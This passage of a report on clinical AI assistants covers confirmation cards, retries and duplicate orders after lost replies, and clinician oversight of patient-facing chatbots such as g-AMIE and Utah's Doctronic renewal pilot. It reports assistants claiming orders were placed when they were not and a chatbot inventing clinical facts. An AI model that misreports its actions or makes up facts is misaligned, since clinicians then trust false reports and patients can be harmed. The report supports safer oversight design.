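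The tests can also change the performance they measure. A doctor with 40 proposals a day, of which 1% are faulty, sees about two real errors a week. If the hospital plants two more each week, errors become twice as common, and people generally find common errors more easily than rare ones. She may then score better on the tests than she would perform without them. That is a reason to continue the tests, provided they don't take up too much of her time.

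A planted overdose is also dangerous. The software has to intercept it after the doctor approves it and before it reaches the record, tell her at once that it was a test, and then show her the real proposal, because the patient still needs potassium. If the interception fails, the hospital has created the error it wanted to prevent. Using fictional patients in a separate training system removes that risk, but then the doctor knows she is being tested.

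## What should happen when a confirmation or the confirmed action fails?

Suppose the doctor reads the potassium card carefully, decides that 30 mEq is too much and says "yes, but 20". Software that recognizes only the "yes" will order the 30 mEq she rejected. After confirmation, an order may also sit unsigned, get lost on its way to the record, arrive twice, or arrive exactly as she approved it and turn out to be a mistake. A repair that suits one of these failures can make another worse. Resending the order helps if the first attempt never arrived, but doubles the dose if it did.

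### "Yes, but 20"

People start to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a survey of twelve languages cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes one important kind of repair, which takes three turns. One person says something, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first can then correct them before anyone acts on the misunderstanding. An assistant that places an order as soon as it hears "yes" gives the clinician no chance to make that correction.

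"Yes, but 20" should therefore count as an edit, which needs a new card and a new approval. A workable rule is that an answer approves an order only if it contains approval and nothing else. "Yes, go ahead" would approve the order, but "yes, after dialysis" would not. The rule will sometimes delay an order needlessly, but pressing a button takes the doctor a second or two.

Spoken answers are harder to handle. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways noise leads to wrong actions. A voice agent can mishear words, for example hearing "fifteen" as "fifty". It can mistake a bystander's words for the user's, which is a danger on a ward round, where a nurse may be saying "yes" to somebody else. It can also act before the user finishes a correction, for example by sending the order while the doctor is still saying "but 20".

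Asking again doesn't guarantee a repair. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested whether voice agents could collect exact values, such as a phone number or the name of a drug, when they spoke by phone with a cooperative simulated caller. A text agent completed all 200 tasks. The voice agents got only 14% to 41% of values right under all three sound conditions, and under 2% of drug names. In 347 cases, an agent first recorded a wrong value. It ended up with the right one 10% of the time when it attempted no repair, 26% when it read the value back, 24% when it asked for the spelling and 35% when it did both. The agents chose when to check, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each method. A script that prescribed spelling, read-back, correction and confirmation raised success by 14 to 31 percentage points, but added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

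A correction can fail even when the user spells it out. In *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a user spelled D-U-N-Z-O and the system still wrote "Zoe". A doctor can avoid this by typing the new dose on the card.

Sometimes the assistant knows that it hasn't understood. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, tested ten responses to this problem in their telephone system for booking meeting rooms. In one group of callers, the system picked a response at random each time. The table shows how often it correctly understood what the caller said next, for seven of the ten:

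| What the system did | Next answer understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explained the situation and the possible answers | 58.5% |
| Briefly listed the possible answers | 56.5% |
| Repeated its own question | 49.2% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

Asking callers to repeat themselves worked almost as badly as saying nothing. Speech recognition has improved a lot since 2005, so the percentages are out of date, but repeating the same words in the same noisy corridor is still likely to fail again. An assistant can't proceed without knowing the dose, but it can ask differently, for example by showing buttons for 20 and 30 mEq. Misunderstandings also reduced callers' chances of completing a booking about twice as much as failures to understand anything. That favours asking when in doubt,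 especially about drugs, because a wrong dose is harder to undo than a wrong room booking.

The assistant should stay silent when nobody was talking to it. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The assistant failed to identify the request about 6% to 7% of the time. Of the 3,030 different utterances behind these failures, 71% were unintended input, such as background conversation or a television. If an assistant picks up such speech while waiting for a confirmation, it should leave the confirmation card open and not count the speech as a yes or a no.

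### Two cards and one "yes"

If two cards are open, one for Maria Keller's potassium and one for another patient's chest X-ray, and the doctor types "yes", software that applies her answer to the newest card may apply it to the wrong one. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists this kind of error among agent failures, describing an agent that acts on a still ambiguous record without first listing the alternatives.

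The assistant should offer the two orders as choices, each identified by patient and action, with "neither" as a third choice. In *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 203 people compared eight ways for a chatbot to respond when it hadn't understood a request, and they preferred a list of options to each of the other seven. Some also liked having a "none of the above" option. Handing over to a person ranked last when the chatbot's first repair worked, but second when it failed. Participants read scripted conversations about shopping, banking and travel, so the study measured their preferences, not which responses prevented errors. Still, it supports offering choices once and then bringing in a person instead of asking a third time.

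A developer can avoid most of this by putting buttons on each card and ignoring a typed "yes" when more than one card is open.

### The facts change before she answers

While the card is open, the laboratory may report a new potassium of 4.1, the patient may leave for dialysis, or the night doctor may order potassium himself. If the software ties each approval to one version of the order and checks the record again before sending the order, it can reject an approval that no longer fits the order or the record. It must then show the reason, because a doctor who sees only "proposal expired" may assume a technical fault and enter the same 30 mEq by hand. A message such as "Not ordered: Dr Osei ordered 40 mEq at 07:15" would show her that she may not need to do anything more.

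The doctor may also have opened another patient's chart in the meantime, and the software should never move the proposal to that chart.

The check can miss recent actions that staff haven't yet recorded. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* reports that staff usually document spoken orders after carrying them out. If a nurse gives potassium at 07:05 on a doctor's spoken instruction, the record may still not show it at 07:20. For automated safety alerts, the paper suggests allowing some time for such orders to appear. An urgent drug can't always wait, so where a double dose would be dangerous, the assistant could ask on the card whether anyone has already given the drug.

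### Nobody answers

An assistant shouldn't treat silence as agreement, even much later. In an example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant tells a user that from now on it will accept invitations whenever her calendar is free. When a new invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it if she agreed, and ask her if she never acknowledged the offer. Human judges agreed with the study's answers in 88% of cases. Similarly, if an assistant announces that it will replace Maria Keller's potassium every morning and the doctor doesn't react, she hasn't given it a standing order.

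Clinicians often accept a drafted order but do not sign it. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alerts offered ready-made orders, which doctors still had to sign after clicking "accept". Doctors signed 33% and 39% of the accepted orders to start the two main types of drug, but 12% and 14% of those to change the dose. They signed about a third of the accepted orders for blood tests and none of those for specialist consultations.

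Samal and colleagues suggest that the doctors changed their minds before signing. That may explain only some of the unsigned drafts, because doctors who saw the alerts signed recommended orders for more patients than doctors who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%). Some had probably ordered the treatment outside the alert. An unsigned draft may therefore mean that a patient has missed a treatment or is already receiving it. If she is already receiving it, a colleague who signs the draft to clear it creates a duplicate order.

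Drafts also wait because signing interrupts other work. Critical care clinicians in *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* put off complicated orders until after the morning round. The software may not help clinicians remember unsigned drafts. *Why Are Digital Health Care Systems Still Poorly Designed* describes a record system that marks signed entries with a symbol but leaves unsigned ones unmarked. The genetic testing project in *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* handles this better by sending draft referrals to the clinician's inbox, where she can sign them without opening each visit. She must give a reason if she declines.

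Every draft from an assistant should have a named owner and a deadline. For example, if nobody has confirmed or declined a draft potassium order by 07:30, the software could remind the doctor and, 15 minutes later, alert the doctor covering for her. It should also withdraw the draft, so that nobody signs it the next day, and tell the covering doctor that the low potassium is still untreated. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of American veterans' care, shows why this message matters with a case in which the system dropped a specialist consultation that an emergency clinician had ordered, and nobody told the patient's primary care doctor to order it again.

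### A refused order comes back

The doctor declines potassium because Maria Keller is about to start dialysis. An hour later, a scheduled routine finds the same potassium result of 3.2 and proposes the same 30 mEq. This can happen if the software stored the doctor's refusal with the closed card instead of with the patient. Every agent that can propose potassium for Maria needs access to the refusal, the reason for it and the event that ends it, such as the first blood result after dialysis. Other clinicians should see the refusal before they order, but it shouldn't block them, because they may know something new.

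Carrying out a refused order is a more serious failure. This could happen, for example, if "decline" closes the card in the chat but leaves a draft in the record, where a colleague signs it along with a dozen others. Declining must therefore cancel the draft too, and the software should check that the draft was cancelled. If the order is already live, staff should stop it as they would any wrong order. The hospital should also look for the fault in the software, because the next refusal could fail the same way.

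### "Ordered", when it wasn't

An assistant may also report an order that it never sent. Fixed rules and judge models can catch most of these false completions, but the assistant still needs a reliable way to check that the orders it did send were saved. A success message from the server isn't always enough. Ghafouri notes that the server in MedAgentBench acknowledges orders without saving them. That is harmless in a test, but in clinical work the assistant should say "ordered" only after it has found the order in the record. It should report the drug and the repeat blood test separately, since one order may be saved without the other.

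Once someone discovers that an order is missing, the assistant shouldn't simply send it, because the approval may have expired and people may have acted on the false report. If the doctor believes that Maria Keller received 30 mEq of potassium on Wednesday morning and sees a level of 3.1 on Thursday, she may conclude that the dose was too small and order a larger one. The correction has to reach her and anyone else who read the false report.

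### The reply goes missing

The hardest failure to repair is an ambiguous write. The agent sends the order for 30 mEq, and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The request may have failed, it may still be on its way, or the EHR may have saved it without showing it yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each possible next step leads to. Applied to the potassium order, this is how much the record ends up ordering:

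| Next step | Request failed | Still on its way | Saved but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 30 mEq | 30 mEq | 30 mEq |
| Send again with a different key | 30 mEq | 60 mEq | 60 mEq |
| Wait without sending again | 0 mEq | 30 mEq | 30 mEq |

The key in the table is a unique code that the agent attaches to its first request. The server stores the code, and if the same code arrives again, it returns the original result instead of creating a second order. This works only if the server supports keys and still has the code stored, and if the repeated request has the same content. Adding a key only on the second attempt doesn't prevent a duplicate, because the first request was sent without it. In FHIR, a program can similarly give an order an identifier and ask the server to create it only if no order with that identifier exists, but servers don't have to support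 this.

Without keys, an agent can check the record before it tries again. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in the most detailed study so far of how clinical agents handle tool failures. The MedToolFault benchmark is based on MedAgentBench's tasks, but it carries out the agents' orders and then inspects the record. It introduces six kinds of fault: a renamed search field, a temporary service error, stale or incomplete results, results for the wrong patient, conflicting sources, and a write whose reply is lost. A run succeeds only if the answer is right, the record contains the required change, and the agent has made no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order.

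Zhan and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models, one of them in two settings, on 255 tasks. In runs with a fault, the models failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time on tasks they could solve without one. MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, re-reads doubtful results, checks that they belong to the right patient and retries failed searches. It raised success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

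For writes, MedGuard lists any matching orders in the record before it sends a new one. If the reply is lost, it lists them again. If exactly one new order has appeared, it treats the write as successful and doesn't repeat it. If no new order has appeared, it sends the order once more. If several new orders have appeared, or if the check itself fails, it treats the outcome as unknown.

In 60 runs, the record system saved the order but its reply was lost. The model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, created 51 duplicate orders under an ordinary rule to retry after an error, five with no added rule and none with MedGuard. Automatic retry, which many programs use by default, was thus much less safe than leaving the decision to the agent. Written instructions to check were also less effective than MedGuard. In a follow-up with the model GPT-OSS-20B, agents succeeded in 70.0% of fault runs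 without help, 69.4% with a checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard.

MedGuard made some agents safer and others less safe. Among 202 fault runs that required a change to the record, the number of runs that left the record in an unsafe state fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. This may be because a weak model that gets past a fault has more opportunity to make a wrong change. In another test, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5's successes from 481 to 297 out of 732. It had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the model kept repeating invalid requests.

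MedGuard's check also works reliably only if a saved order is visible at once and nobody else is writing to the record. When Zhan and colleagues briefly hid a saved order, all four models they tested failed in all 60 runs, because MedGuard sends another order when it finds no new one. When a second program was writing similar orders, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard, compared with 3 without it. On a ward, several people may write to one patient's record within minutes. If the night doctor orders the same 30 mEq at about the same time, MedGuard could wrongly identify the doctor's order as its own.

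Even strong models can duplicate an action when they don't receive a reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on 25,930 simulated office tasks, such as charging a customer or sending an email. The six strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs when the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, because they checked first, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

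Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a request has either failed for good or will arrive in an hour. Until it arrives, the record looks the same in both cases, so an agent that eventually resends the order in the first case will also resend it in the second, creating a duplicate when the original arrives. Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait left duplicates in 16% of runs.

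Keys worked much better, cutting the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4% when every service accepted them. None of the 432 delayed requests that an agent repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it on the second attempt. Models can also pick the wrong key. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 decisions when it saw no other. When the prompt also listed an invalid "candidate recovery key", it used the right one in only 10. Two larger models didn't make this mistake. Ordinary software should create the key and attach it to every attempt, so the model never has to choose.

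Li's tasks and those in RetryBench were simulations and did not involve patients. But the same problem applies to the potassium order. A hospital can ask its EHR vendor whether the system accepts keys, how long it stores them and how long a request can take to appear.

### The order goes through and was wrong

Staff usually repair a wrong order with a reversing entry, which cancels the order or marks it as an error while keeping the original in the history. Deleting the order is unsafe because a nurse or pharmacist may already have seen it, and an investigator will need it later. If the assistant ordered 300 mEq instead of 30, the record should show the order for 300, its cancellation and the new order for 30. Staff also need to check linked orders, since a repeat test timed for the original order may come at the wrong time for the new one.

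How much the reversal achieves depends on how far the order has gone. While it is a draft, cancelling it is enough. Once the pharmacy has it, someone has to make sure the pharmacy stops work on it. After a nurse has collected the drug, the nurse may see a change in the record too late, so somebody should phone or go to the bedside. If the patient has taken the potassium, nobody can undo the dose, so a doctor assesses the patient, decides on monitoring and treatment, and explains what happened. Ivry and colleagues count a wrong order as a violation even if the agent later cancels it, and Li does the same for a duplicate that the agent later reverses. Hospitals should also include reversed errors in their error counts.

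Prescriptions sent to outside pharmacies are especially easy to cancel in the clinic's records but not at the pharmacy. According to *CancelRx Case Study*, a 2003 study found that pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the drugs that clinicians had stopped in their own records. CancelRx is an electronic cancellation message from the clinic's record system that can deactivate the prescription in the pharmacy's software. Earlier studies cited in *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* found that it succeeded about 92% to 93% of the time, so staff would still have to resolve roughly one cancellation in 13.

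*CancelRx implementation* reports on 59 cancellations that researchers observed three months after one health system introduced CancelRx. Of these, 48 arrived through CancelRx. In four cases, the software couldn't find the matching prescription, for example because it had moved to another pharmacy, and a pharmacist had to find it by hand. A pharmacist could also reply "No Match Found". If an assistant treated this reply as "cancelled", the patient could still collect the drug.

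Some clinicians have instead typed the instruction to stop a drug into a new prescription. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million prescriptions for such notes. A language model could easily make the same mistake, so it needs a separate tool for cancelling prescriptions. It should report success only when the pharmacy's system confirms the cancellation.

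Patients sometimes notice errors that everyone else has missed. In Samal and colleagues' trial, patients caught four drug orders that had been placed in error. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug she had never taken, on her visit summary.

### Handing over to a person

When the software can't establish what happened, a person has to take over. Li found that agents sometimes judge when to hand over better with fewer tools. When a service gave them no way to check whether an action had succeeded, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs with a hidden success or delay. Duplicate actions were less common (13%) than when agents could check for themselves (28% to 31%), because a check can miss a delayed request. A promise that the software will verify actions can also make an agent less cautious. With such a promise, one model asked for help in 3% of runs with delayed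 requests, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

Li's operator knew the true outcome and answered within 15 simulated minutes. An on-call hospital doctor knows less and may be busy, so the message to her has to be more detailed. "Potassium order failed" would encourage her to order it again. A better message would read: "Maria Keller, 30 mEq potassium by mouth, sent 07:21, no reply. It may still appear. Check with the pharmacy before ordering more." Someone should also be responsible for noticing if she doesn't respond.

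The manual fallback is the ordinary ordering screen or, if the whole record system is down, the telephone and the hospital's paper forms. Before the doctor uses it, the software must stop the agent from trying again. Otherwise, she could order 30 mEq by hand and the agent's retry could succeed a minute later, leaving the patient with two orders. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel a request it has already sent, so the pharmacist should know that a second order may arrive.

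These steps depend on a log that shows what happened in what order. Victoroff (2012), in *Electronic health records*, argues that the meaning of an electronic signature becomes ambiguous when software fills in entries and tracks users automatically. A doctor's name beside "30 mEq" doesn't show whether she said "yes" or "yes, but 20". For each order, the log should keep her original answer, the software's interpretation of it, the version on her screen, the key, every attempt and reply, the result of each check and the name of whoever took over. It also needs a separate entry for "no reply", because software that can record only "success" or "failure" will misreport an unknown outcome.

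### A recovery procedure

A hospital could combine these repairs into one procedure for its software and staff. This version is an illustration, not medical guidance:

1. **Protect the patient.** If a wrong or duplicate drug could already be on its way to her, phone the nurse before investigating anything else.
2. **Stop the agent.** Switch off automatic retries for this order, but keep its key and its log.
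3. **State the outcome.** Tell the doctor "ordered", "not ordered" or "unknown". Use "ordered" only when the order is visible in the record.
4. **Settle her answer.** If it is unclear what she approved, show the choices once, including "none of these". If that fails, open the ordering screen.
5. **Check the facts again.** Look at the patient, the latest results, other active orders, doses already given and earlier refusals. If any of them changes the decision, show her the change and ask for a new approval.
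6. **Search for the order.** Use its key or identifier, because a similar order may belong to someone else.
7. **Send again only with protection.** If the order is missing, the approval is still valid and the server still recognises the original key, repeat the identical request with that key. Otherwise, go to step 9.
8. **Reverse what is wrong.** Cancel the order without deleting it, correct any linked tests, and get confirmation from the pharmacy. If the patient has received any of the drug, a doctor takes over her care and tells her.
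9. **Hand over what is still unknown.** Give a named person the patient, the order, the time of each attempt and a deadline. Warn the pharmacist before anyone orders the drug by hand.
10. **Close the case.** Check that the record holds exactly the orders the doctor wants, correct any false message that people have read, and report the failure to whoever maintains the assistant.

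## How does review work when the patient is the one talking to the assistant?

In the potassium examples, the doctor who approved the order had also asked for it, so she could compare the card with what she had in mind. When a patient talks to the assistant, the reviewing clinician wasn't in the conversation. A clinician who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message can at least start from the patient's own account. A clinician reviewing the assistant's conversation with a patient gets answers to the assistant's questions, and nothing on the screen shows her whether it left out a question it should have asked.

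The patient may also act before anyone has checked anything. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably heartburn, he may take an antacid and go to bed, and a correction the next morning may come too late. Researchers and companies have tried at least three arrangements:

| Arrangement | When a clinician looks | What the patient has received by then |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous review | After the conversation | Questions, but no diagnosis or plan |
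| Live supervision | During the conversation | Whatever the assistant has just written |
| Review withdrawn in stages | Before each action at first, later afterwards, then only for a sample | Nothing at first, later the approved prescription |

### An interview without advice

Google tested asynchronous review with g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of its medical chatbot AMIE. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents, all built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

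The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It first collects the medical history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions that help tell them apart. At the end it summarises the patient's answers, asks whether the summary is right, and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.

The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. It looks for individualised medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or recommendation (such as a drug, test or referral) tailored to the patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The dialogue agent already has instructions not to give advice, but worried patients often ask directly what is wrong, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them.

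The note-writing agent then turns the transcript into a SOAP note, which has four standard parts: the patient's account (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), possible diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and plan.

A primary care physician reviews the case in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Google designed with the help of 10 physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, but not the transcript. She then either signs off on the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

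### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: with g-AMIE, with a physician early in independent practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

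g-AMIE withheld advice in 90% of conversations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians (71.7%). One physician told a patient "i will order blood work" before the reviewer had agreed to it. g-AMIE's lapses were milder, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, and the rater judged none of them to be definite advice.

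The 90% figure relies on a single rater per conversation, and it is hard to judge what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed 80% of the time. Withholding advice also doesn't prevent every early reaction, since a patient who is asked five questions about blood clots may draw her own conclusion.

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3%). Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That comparison leaves out follow-up visits. If the patients in the other four scenarios each needed a full consultation afterwards, the saving would fall to about a third. Doctors also have to type in text consultations, so the saving compared with a spoken visit could be different.

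### Did the reviewers improve the drafts?

The reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). Edits more often improved the diagnostic quality of notes written by physicians (20%) and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants (16.7%).

Independent raters approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In another 43.3% they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there wasn't enough information to send one. An acceptance rate of 93.3% is therefore a poor measure of how good the accepted messages were.

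These results support the earlier argument that a reviewer can spoil a correct proposal. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians who did the same interviews, so a reviewer who changed it was often changing something correct. But random edits could also produce part of the pattern, because a top-rated note can only stay the same or get worse, while a poor one has room to improve. Vedadi and colleagues mention this effect, regression towards the mean, as a possible explanation.

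The ratings may also miss some of what the reviewers contributed. In their qualitative analysis, Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected statements g-AMIE had made up. Reviewers often added urgent tests or a higher level of care, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor can catch this error by comparing the note with the transcript, and catching it matters more than whether she would have ranked the diagnoses differently.

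A hospital could therefore give the reviewer a narrower job than rewriting the note. She could check the stated facts against the transcript, decide whether the interview covered enough, and look for missing urgent steps. If she disagrees with the leading diagnosis, she could ask a colleague or talk to the patient before changing it. Nobody has tested whether this works better, but it would focus her effort where the study found some benefit.

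The study's conditions could have made the reviewers do worse than they would in practice. They had no training in the task, couldn't contact the patient themselves, and had no real clinic's rules on which tests were available. Several said in interviews that the cockpit gave them too few ways to escalate a case. Reviewing also took considerable effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the comparison to judge how clinicians perform in real care, because the workflow was built around the AI and unfamiliar to the people in it. The 60 scenarios were also constructed cases with known answers, and the actors playing patients would forget which tablets they took only if that was in the script.

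### A doctor watching every conversation

The next AMIE study used real patients and, unlike g-AMIE, let the chatbot tell them what might be wrong. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

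A physician watched each conversation live over a video call, on which the patient shared her screen. Seven internists took turns in this role, with their cameras off during the chat. They had instructions to step in for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient would harm herself or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
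- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors spoke to patients about something in the conversation three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as if it were still to come. A clinic that removed the supervisors would lose this kind of input as well as the ability to stop a conversation.

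No stops in 100 conversations sounds very safe, but it is weak evidence about rare harms. If each conversation has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n conversations, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. With no stops in 100 conversations, the study is compatible with a rate of up to three per 100. At that rate, about 43 of the 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study would have needed a stop. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop, which is 20 years for one clinic at the study's pace of 100 conversations in eight months.

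Even the 3% limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Two participants still turned out during the chat to have one of these concerns, because the reason given for the appointment wasn't what they wanted to talk about. Such patients would regularly use an assistant open to the public. Participants also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

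The visit was meant to be a second safeguard, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that the treating clinicians completed, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Two patients also missed their appointments, one because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit and the other because the symptoms had gone. Both saw their doctors later and came to no harm, but they had received a list of possible diagnoses without the planned discussion. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%, so patients who remember only the first diagnosis will often remember an incorrect one.

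Live supervision takes a physician's full attention for the whole conversation, in addition to the visit that follows, so it suits a trial better than routine care. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less demanding form at Alan, a telehealth company. A general practitioner must rate every reply from Alan's chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over. The number of available doctors still limits the number of conversations.

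### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI service that renews existing prescriptions for people in Utah. At first, a doctor must approve every action, but this requirement is later removed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, and the service opened in January 2026.

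The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), it can renew about 190 medicines, and a renewal costs $4. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health.

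The agreement has review shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | 5% to 10% each month, plus quarterly and annual analyses |

In every phase, the AI must pass a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, too much clinical complexity, signs of a complication from the drug, or a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) describes a case from January in which a reporter asked to renew a normally eligible prescription that they had recently refilled. The service refused and transferred the request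 to a doctor on video.

Axios and Nonalgorithmic describe a stricter first phase than the signed agreement does, with 250 reviews for each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, from heart drugs to contraceptives, so physicians would review at least 2,250 requests in advance instead of 250. Separate counts also make sense clinically, because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that renewals of blood thinners would be safe.

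The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its description of the phases sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 1.2%, and 1,250 would rule out rates above 0.24%. Both figures assume that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error, which the experiments on AI drafts give good reason to doubt.

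### What the pilot has found so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. In phase one, a doctor can stop these renewals before they reach the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor would find them afterwards, and the agreement sets no deadline for that review. In phase three, a random sample of 5% to 10% would include only about three to seven of them.

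A disputed renewal isn't necessarily dangerous. The state's undated status note, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months and lists no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the reported disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system could exploit, but the state judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

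The newest figures come from data that journalists obtained and the radio station KUER published in October, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state and have flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If all the reviewed renewals were completed ones, those 13 make up at least 2.2% of the renewals reviewed, and more if the volunteers have reviewed only some of the completed renewals.

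On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal. That answers the objection for phase one but not for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

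The pilot was still running in November, according to Nonalgorithmic. Its original 12 months ended in late October, so continued legal protection would have required the one extension the agreement allows. It is less clear how far the pilot has phased out doctors' approval. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 per class, at most two classes could have left phase one by the end of September. The wider programme has grown. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

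### What a patient can confirm

All three systems ask patients to check facts, and patients are the best source for some of them. A patient knows whether she takes her tablets, what happened when she last had penicillin, and where it hurts. Her confirmation is less useful for information she has never seen.

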